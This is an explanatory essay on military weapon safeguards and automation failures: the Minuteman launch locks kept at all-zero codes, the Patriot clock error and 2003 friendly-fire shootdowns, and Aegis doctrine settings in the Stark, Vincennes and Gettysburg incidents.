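Even if Blair is right about the zeros, a crew member could not have started a nuclear war just by flipping the enable switch. HuffPost points out that the launch process also involved two keys, locked safes and verified launch codes. But some of these protections depended on the crew following the rules. According to Blair, crew members had been sleeping on duty long before SAC allowed it, and the Air Force had ignored this. While one officer slept, the other would have had a good chance of turning both keys by using a spoon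 and some string.

### How a chain of command can defeat a safeguard

According to Blair, launch crews kept the code at zeros because their written checklist required it. A crew that dialled in a secret number of its own would have been breaking the rules, so better training and stricter discipline would only have made crews more reliable at keeping the lock open.

The change would also have been hard to notice. SAC could apply one setting to its whole Minuteman force, which grew to 1,000 missiles while McNamara was in office, so every crew's panel would have looked the same. Nobody ever launched a Minuteman in war, so nobody could have learned from combat that the lock was useless. According to Blair, McNamara did not find out until 2004.

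Whether this was an unsanctioned change depends on what McNamara had ordered. If he required SAC to keep the code from the crews, SAC broke his order. If he required only that the locks be installed and let SAC choose the codes, SAC had the authority to use eight zeros, although doing so defeated the locks' purpose. His reaction suggests that he had never knowingly given SAC that choice, but neither he nor Blair mentions the wording of an order.

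SAC had reason to worry, because an inhibit can also stop a crew with a genuine order. Bellovin notes that the Pentagon was very worried that faults in the locks or procedures could prevent the use of nuclear weapons. In wartime, an attack might also kill the people who held the codes. Some of the resistance was political. Bellovin writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

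The 1977 design answered much of the practical objection by putting the unlock code in the launch order itself, so a crew without the code would normally have had no valid order to launch either. A garbled digit could still stop an authorised launch. SAC could have raised that risk with the defense secretary and asked him to drop the requirement, but Blair says it kept quiet, which would mean SAC made the decision for him.

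### How to check that an inhibit is active

An inspector visiting a control centre in 1973 would have found the panel in place, the wheels turning and the crew doing their checks correctly, but could not have told from this whether the crew could enable the missiles by themselves.

Launch tests would not have revealed an all-zero code either. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how the United States now tests its nuclear forces from the sending of the message to the release of the weapon, and estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out. Simulated Minuteman launches take place twice a year. A missile with a code that everyone knows would pass this kind of test at least as easily as one with a secret code.

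Testing the lock with a wrong code could also mislead an inspector. If Blair is right, the missiles would not respond to the crew's launch command without the eight zeros. An inspector who dialled 12345678 would have seen the lock hold and might have correctly reported that the mechanism worked, without discovering that the code was not secret.

A better inspection would test what the crew can do without authorisation. Inspectors would put an ordinary crew at a real panel connected to a simulator, send no launch message, and ask the crew to enable the missile using anything they know or can find in the control centre. If the crew succeed, the inhibit is not active. The inspectors would then send a valid code to check that the lock opens when it should.

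They would also need to find out who chose the code, who knows it and when it last changed. Today the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command provide the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, so the Air Force no longer has sole control over them.

The inspectors should report to someone outside the command they inspect and base their inspections on what the civilian leaders asked for. If Blair remembers his checklist correctly, an inspector who relied on it in 1973 would have marked a crew down for having any number on the panel other than eight zeros.

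## Patriot: a clock error in 1991 and three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

Like the Minuteman crews in Blair's account, the Patriot crews in the 1991 and 2003 failures were mostly using the settings their superiors wanted. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and another American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. Nobody had tested some of the approved settings under realistic conditions, and in one case testers had found the danger but nobody had removed it.

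### How a battery engages a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile leaves the crew much less time than an aircraft does, so the computer performs more of the steps itself. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes those steps. The radar sends out pulses and at first processes every echo along the beam. If an echo looks like a Scud, the type of missile Iraq was firing, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the echo to predict where it will be next. It then sets a window, called a range gate, around that position and checks whether the object appears there. If it does, the computer treats it as a Scud and from then on processes only the echoes inside the window, which moves with the missile. Once the missile is in range, the battery can fire.

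Whether the battery fires depends on how the crew have set it up. The operators tell the computer which kinds of object to engage, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles, and choose whether each shot needs their command (semi-automatic mode) or not (automatic mode). The launchers must also be in their ready state, not on standby. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, adds in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

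The crew can also restart the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets its clock to zero. In 1991 the crews did not know that this control was critical to safety.

### A clock that ran slow

Patriot's clock counted the time since the last restart as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a missile's position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has endless digits in binary, just as one third does in decimals. The computer was a 1970s design with 24-bit registers, so it cut the fraction short, which made every converted time slightly too small.

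GAO gives the total error but not the error in each tenth of a second, which takes one division. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the computed time was 0.3433 seconds too small:

0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

The clock therefore lost about 95 billionths of a second in every tenth of a second. Cutting off the binary fraction after 23 places gives the same figure.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
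|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns come from GAO. The last scales up a measurement from Israel, where a battery's window had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Once the shift reaches 50 per cent, the missile is at the edge of the window and the battery cannot track it. After 100 hours, the centre of the window was two and a half window-widths from the missile.

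The shift in metres is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, and GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The missile would have been far outside the window at either speed.

A slow clock would not normally cause this much trouble, because if two times are wrong by the same amount, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. Some part of the calculation presumably used a more accurate time, but GAO does not say which part.

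### A warning without a number

The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, where a battery would keep moving to avoid detection and would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities, and some ran for days. The Army had not planned for these conditions, and it tested the system's endurance only after the failure.

The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli measurement on 11 February 1991. Its officials assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking missiles. The calculation is a simple proportion, since a window that shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours.

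On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, and said that better software was coming. The message did not say how long was too long. Army officials said they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detail.

Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February. It could not track the missile and did not fire. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport. Installing new software took a battery out of action for an hour or two. Restarting the system every few hours would have kept the clock error small, and each restart would have taken at most 90 seconds.

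In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better-run Army could not have prevented the failure. He is probably right about where the error came from, but the project office knew about it by 21 February and was already writing to the crews. Adding an instruction to restart the system every few hours might have saved the 28 soldiers.

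### The recorders American commanders left unused

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders decided not to use them because they believed a recorder could shut the system down unexpectedly. GAO mentions no test or incident that supported this belief. Israeli commanders did use recorders on their batteries and shared the data with the U.S. Army, which is probably how the project office learned about the shifting window.

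The American commanders had the authority to make this decision, and their worry was reasonable, since a shutdown during an attack would have left people undefended. But without recordings they had no good way to see what else might be going wrong.

American recordings could have corrected the project office's mistaken belief about how long American batteries ran. A recording from a single battery that had run for two days would have shown that the Israeli case was not unusual and that the warning needed to specify a run time. The recordings might not have produced the software correction any sooner, because the Israeli data had already prompted it.

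### How automatic fire became normal

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that his company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been a target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

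Hawley recalls that some in the Army favoured automatic mode even before Patriot entered service in 1984, but that the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. The Army adopted it in the 1991 war because ballistic missiles fly too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. Crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with automatic mode and relied on it more after the war. The Army also reduced its crews' experience and training.

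Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. He says an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003, but the Army Research Laboratory published a version of it only in 2005, after the shootdowns. Others shared his concern, and operational tests between the 1991 and 2003 wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but it had no general role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage.

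In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the objects classified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A classification rule that is safe when most of the objects in the sky are enemy missiles can therefore become dangerous when most are friendly aircraft, even if the error rate stays the same. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft.

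### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710, a Royal Air Force bomber, was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery detected it and displayed it to the battery's crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

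The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile found around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

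Two IFF problems removed the Tornado's main protection. Its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning, so it did not send the encrypted Mode 4 reply that would have stopped the engagement. The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. It may have slightly overstated their effect, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

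The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

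### The F-16

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a military spokesman cited in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

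Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly aircraft often enough to frighten the aircrews. Benjamin Lambeth, an air-power analyst quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes pilots manoeuvring hard, dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar) and calling control planes to get a Patriot to break its lock.

It is less clear how the Patriot crew had set up their battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, an operator-supervised weapon had become autonomous simply because its operators had left. But StrategyPage gives no source, so the claim is weak evidence.

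### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles, and automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. Hawley says batteries therefore stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as an improvised way to block firing. The computer could choose a target and prepare to engage it, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

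On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports U.S. Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the planes for a missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made everyone more confident in the others.

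However, the two batteries' reports were not independent. Hawley says the "missile" was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". Their agreement was therefore weak evidence. Similarly, the Newport torpedo station's depth recorder agreed with the torpedo's own depth gear because both had the same error.

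The officer directing the engagement at battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer had already targeted a ballistic missile that did not exist, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight, found the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

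The Washington Post's account differs on one important point, saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions could come from the same order, because with the batteries set up this way, an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire, whatever the officer meant. Hawley's version is probably more useful, because he studied the incident for the Army and explains how the launch happened, which Central Command's published summary apparently did not.

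### Whose settings they were

The crews chose very little of this. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crews' main decision was to fire within the minute they had, as they were trained to do.

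The broad missile criteria were a default. The British summary does not identify who could have narrowed them for Iraq, and nothing in it suggests that the battery's crew could. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

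The crew had no Mode 1 codes, which had to come from outside the battery. The inquiry thought the poor link to headquarters might have made them hard to get. Neither a default setting nor an order had left the crew without them. Somebody should have noticed that a battery without these codes or its proper communications equipment was more likely to fire on friendly aircraft, and tightened its rules for firing until both arrived.

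Automatic mode and the launchers' standby state were both authorized, each for a good reason, but nobody seems to have examined the two together. A short drill in which a battery on standby received a false track and an order to make ready would have revealed the problem before it killed anyone. Commanders had introduced the standby state in the field within days, for safety, and not everyone using it understood it.

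Part of the F/A-18 engagement may have been unsanctioned, however. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details. Central Command decided against any discipline. Hawley says an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. He thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

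### Why supervision failed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that they mostly cannot. People who watch a machine that is nearly always right become slower to notice its faults and to take over once they notice. An operator-supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew therefore works much like an autonomous one, even if someone is at the console.

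His team blamed two habits, which he describes in an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, which he calls undisciplined automation. Crews had then trusted the machine too much, which he calls automation misuse. The team was reluctant to blame the crews, because the Army had taught them to behave this way.

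The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because the identification problems left them with so little time and information. The Tornado may be an exception, since the British inquiry thought a short delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the plane. But sometimes the target will be a real missile, and waiting will be dangerous. Ding's argument is stronger for the F/A-18, because two batteries and their headquarters all had the same false evidence.

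### What changed afterwards

The quickest and crudest change came after a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat. It protected friendly aircraft but increased the risk from missiles, though no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

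The Army later made an engineering change that added a control called Weapon Safe. It requires an operator to consent to each engagement and avoids the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. Field personnel had tried to improvise such a setting. Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because making a launcher ready would no longer have released a missile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had already decided to fire, so the control would have done little to prevent that incident.

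The British recommendations, which dealt more directly with the Tornado, included an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board said IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever won enough support to fix it. The Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

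The Board said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in the 2003 incidents. Data had also been lacking in 1991, when American commanders declined to connect recorders to their Patriots.

Training changed less than the equipment. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's labels. But Hawley says it did not make the courses much longer and kept moving people to other jobs before they became expert. His team showed with an operational unit that harder, more deliberate practice worked. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little effort to change how they taught. In a later trial, the Pentagon's head of operational testing found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

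Ding thinks these measures did not address the main cause, which is that the American military usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and brings in its users near the end, when a basic change is too expensive. Hawley makes much the same criticism. This criticism explains well why the automatic mode gave operators so few ways to intervene, but it explains less about the missing codes or the readiness order, which were problems of running a war with the equipment at hand.

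Testing became somewhat more realistic, at least in intention. In 2005 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E later reported that a newer software version went through a user test that began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with its second round of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of new Patriot software were still producing incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

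## Warship air defences: settings the captain is meant to change

Patriot crews in 2003 had little say over the rules their computer used to classify aircraft. The captain of an American warship with the Aegis combat system has much more, because the Navy expects captains to decide in advance how the ship's computers should react to whatever approaches. A setting that suits the open ocean may be dangerous near a busy airport, and only someone on board can know which situation the ship is in. The settings trade the risk of not firing at an attacker against the risk of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, and American crews have still made both errors. The crew of the frigate *Stark* did not fire at an attacker in 1987. The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, and the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024.

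### How a captain sets Aegis

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, which develops and supports the Navy's ships and their combat systems, the radar first detects an object, then a group of computers called Command and Decision merges the reports of several sensors into one track, and finally the operators select a weapon.

Captains shape what happens between the second step and the third by writing doctrine statements. Each statement is a rule that describes a kind of track by features such as its position, speed, height and identity, then sets what the system may do about a match and how much confirmation it needs from a person. The captain can have several statements ready and activate or deactivate them as the situation changes. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Department of Defense specification for the manuals that accompany warship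 combat systems, calls this doctrine management and says that crews insert doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions.

A doctrine statement is still an employment setting, even though writing one looks a little like programming. The captain chooses from conditions and actions the designers provided, and cannot add a new kind of condition or change how the radar measures speed.

Confirmation ranges from manual to fully automatic. In manual operation, the crew pick the target, assign the weapon and order it to fire. In semi-automatic operation, the system waits for consent before firing, as on Patriot. In automatic operation, it fires at anything that matches the statement unless someone stops it. Each statement sets its own level of confirmation, so a ship can be automatic against one kind of track and manual against all the others.

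A separate inhibit can prevent firing whatever the mode. When *Vincennes* went into action in 1988, one of her two close-in guns was in its automatic anti-aircraft mode with "hold fire" switched on, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Her long-range missiles left their launcher only after the captain turned a firing key. Whoever removes an inhibit has to remember which mode the weapon is in, and the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 apparently did not remember.

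The captain cannot always be in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship. In the captain's absence, the tactical action officer on watch there is responsible for the proper use of the ship's weapons, according to Integrated Publishing's training text *Detect to Engage Sequence*. The captain also sets how much latitude this officer has to release weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Orders*, a set of slides from a Navy course for future captains, asks them how much they plan to give and tells them to put the answer in writing. It also recommends agreeing on criteria for engagement beforehand, so that the crew can move quickly from peace to combat.

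### A doctrine statement in plain words

The Navy keeps real statements secret, and the published report on *Vincennes* has a heading for combat systems doctrine with nothing under it. An invented one might read as follows:

*If a track is coming towards the ship from the east, is within 15 miles, is flying below 500 feet at more than 450 knots, and nobody has identified it as friendly, prepare two missiles against it and ask for permission to fire.*

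This describes an anti-ship missile skimming the sea. At 600 knots, it covers 10 nautical miles a minute, so the crew have at most 90 seconds from the first match to the impact. If an operator takes 20 seconds to check the track and the captain takes another 20 to decide, that leaves 50 seconds for the ship's missiles to launch, fly out and hit. If three missiles arrive together, the crew may have to make three such decisions in the same 90 seconds. A captain who expects that kind of attack may change the ending to "and fire unless someone objects", which turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one.

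Every condition in the first half also relies on a guess about what will be in the sky. The height limit excludes airliners at cruising altitude, but also missiles that dive from high up. The restriction to targets in the east protects friendly aircraft returning from the west, but only until their carrier moves to the other side of the ship.

The last condition depends on the ship's IFF equipment. If that equipment breaks down, the ship may not receive replies from friendly aircraft, and the statement will then cover those aircraft too unless someone identifies them another way. A breakdown can therefore widen what the statement permits without the captain changing it.

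### USS *Stark*: a ship with its defences on stand-by

*Stark* did not have Aegis, but her captain also decided how automatic her defences should be. Shortly after 9 p.m. on 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at her in the central Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the pilot apparently mistook the frigate for an Iranian vessel. Both missiles hit, killing 37 of the crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated for the Navy. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) provided in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act, found that the crew never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

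Most of the ship's defences were in a restrictive state. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can track and shoot down a missile by itself, was on stand-by throughout the attack. One of the two radars that could have directed the ship's other weapons was also on stand-by. The other was searching, but nobody locked it on to the fighter until seconds before the first impact. The launchers for chaff, which might have decoyed the missiles, were unarmed until the last minute.

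Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. A message that arrived before the attack repeated this. Their rules of engagement said that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack. The crew tracked the fighter on their own radar for the last eight minutes. When it was 43 miles away, a petty officer asked to send it a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. About two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and at first nobody noticed.

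When the tactical action officer did notice, at about 9.07 p.m., the pilot was launching his first missile. The crew then tried to ready the defences. Someone telephoned the captain's cabin and got no answer. The Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet with a senior technician's permission but without telling the tactical action officer. An officer went to man the weapons console and found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it. A sailor had to go out on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds. The first missile hit at about 9.09.

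In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, explained that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That was a real risk in the Gulf. But a restrictive setting is safe only if the crew can switch out of it before the threat arrives, and *Stark*'s crew had about two minutes. The arrangement depended on people being at the right stations and recognising the danger early, and neither happened.

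Accounts differ on what the Phalanx was set to. Brindel said it was in manual. Sharp's investigators found that it was on stand-by the whole time and that nobody had put it in manual. A chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* has the crew switching it to stand-by at about 9.08, which would mean that it had been in some other mode until then. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, unnamed officials said that it should have sounded an alarm even in manual, and that they found its silence troubling. If the investigators are right, the captain was wrong about one of the most important settings on his ship, and the Phalanx may have been silent because it was on stand-by.

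He and his watch also disagreed about the ship's state of readiness. He believed he had set condition yellow, which the Navy uses when hostilities are probable. The tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed the ship was at white, a lower level of alert.

Switching the gun to automatic might not have been enough. The crew never turned the ship to give her weapons a clear line of fire, which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, kept the Phalanx from engaging. A badly connected wire had also made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently. The crew had not fired it for practice or calibration since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area. A captain who distrusted automatic mode therefore had no recent evidence of how the gun would behave in it.

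Brindel later argued in a letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, that the watch had been deficient but that the main cause was radars and electronics that did not work as advertised. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Sharp's argument is stronger for the fighter, which the crew saw in plenty of time. Brindel's is stronger for the missiles, since it was a lookout who reported them, and his report never reached the tactical action officer.

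### USS *Vincennes*: the crew's account and the tapes

After the attack on *Stark*, the Navy revised its rules in the Gulf to make clear that captains did not have to be shot at before firing. Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation.

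The captain of *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the key himself; the ship's Aegis system did not make the decision. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of his two main guns had jammed. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and it was flying towards him. Nobody on board answered the radio warnings. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back at that distance because his crew had detected no military radar signals from the aircraft. He made his final decision in less than a minute.

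Two false reports had shaped his view of the aircraft. The first was that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had briefly received an IFF reply in a military mode that American intelligence associated with those fighters, but Flight 655 was sending only a civilian code. The operator had set his equipment's range gate at the distance of Bandar Abbas. Unlike Patriot's, the gate did not follow the target automatically, so someone had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal that day, and he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

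The second report, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on details of air tracks. He called it out repeatedly over an internal circuit and was yelling by the end. By his account, the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. He thought it had earlier reached 11,000 feet, so a descent starting 12 miles out would have brought it to about 8,000 feet at nine miles. The ship's radar showed it above 13,000 feet at that point and still climbing.

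Investigators know this because Aegis recorded it. A courier took the magnetic tapes from the ship to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, which extracted nearly all the data. The head of the laboratory's Aegis office said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. The radar showed the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. The airliner's transponder, which reported its height independently, also showed a steady climb, to 12,900 feet just before the missiles hit. Information from another American ship, USS *Sides*, supported the tapes.

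Without the tapes, people might well have accepted the descent as fact. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, and the ship's report to headquarters after the shootdown repeated it. The investigators could not establish that the four crew members had reached their view independently, and they probably had not, since they shared a voice circuit. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the accounts differed from the tapes. Their best explanation was stress and what they called scenario fulfillment, in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. People can make this error without lying, so an investigator cannot find it by looking for dishonest witnesses, which makes recorded data more valuable.

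The recordings covered settings as well as the aircraft. The laboratory could reconstruct every button press by the operators of the Command and Decision consoles, and its specialists also examined which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled. An outsider could therefore check how *Vincennes* was set up without relying on anyone's memory, which was harder to do for the Phalanx on *Stark*. But the laboratory could not extract data from the display system, which limited what it could learn about the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers.

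The tapes were of no use to the crew during the engagement, although the same data were available to them. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had a small read-out of the aircraft's altitude in front of him but did not check it. He later said that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain's large screens could not display altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

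Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was approaching a ship in combat and not answering. Crowe is right that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. But the captain had already waited once for lack of a single piece of evidence, so an accurate report might have made him wait again.

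The invented statement above would not have matched Flight 655, which was flying at 383 knots and far above 500 feet. This does not justify handing the decision to the computer, because a captain worried about F-14s would have written a statement with a much higher ceiling, and Flight 655, misidentified in the same way, could have matched it.

The most consequential setting Rogers changed was the arrangement of his crew. For the Gulf, he moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to advise on the wider air picture, and a less experienced officer took over that man's usual post. Rogers had the authority to do this, and the crew practised the new arrangement in exercises in May. Crist still judged, in hindsight, that the arrangement had removed a double check on the information that reached the captain. The exercises had not revealed this, perhaps because they did not combine a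 gunboat battle with an ambiguous aircraft.

### USS *Gettysburg*: a friendly jet taken for a missile

On 22 December 2024 *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. As the carrier's fighters returned from a strike on Yemen, the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both, according to Business Insider. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and another narrowly missed the second jet. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

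The pilot of the first jet was descending towards the carrier when he saw the missile rise, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The British Tornado of 2003 had also looked like it was attacking when it approached its base. An aircraft returning to a carrier has to fly low and towards the ships that protect it, so its flight path is weak evidence of hostility. Those ships have to rely more on identification, and *Gettysburg*'s equipment was in poor condition.

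The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

The most specific account of the equipment comes from a partisan website, Conservative Free Press. Its article *Navy's Shocking Mistake* quotes the investigators as finding "significant degradation" in the systems that identify friendly aircraft, including IFF and a data link through which friendly units report their positions. The site is a poor source, but its account fits the failed equipment that Air Force Times describes. If the account is accurate, *Gettysburg* was in the state that the invented statement illustrates, and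 any rule or habit that treated a missing friendly signal as suspicious had become more dangerous, even if nobody had changed a setting.

The degraded equipment was a reason to tighten the conditions for firing while the carrier's aircraft were returning. For example, the captain could have required a second source of identification for any track near their route home, or a call to the carrier before each shot. Both would have taken time, and Houthi missiles were a real threat. AP reports that regular missile attacks put the carrier's crew under stress.

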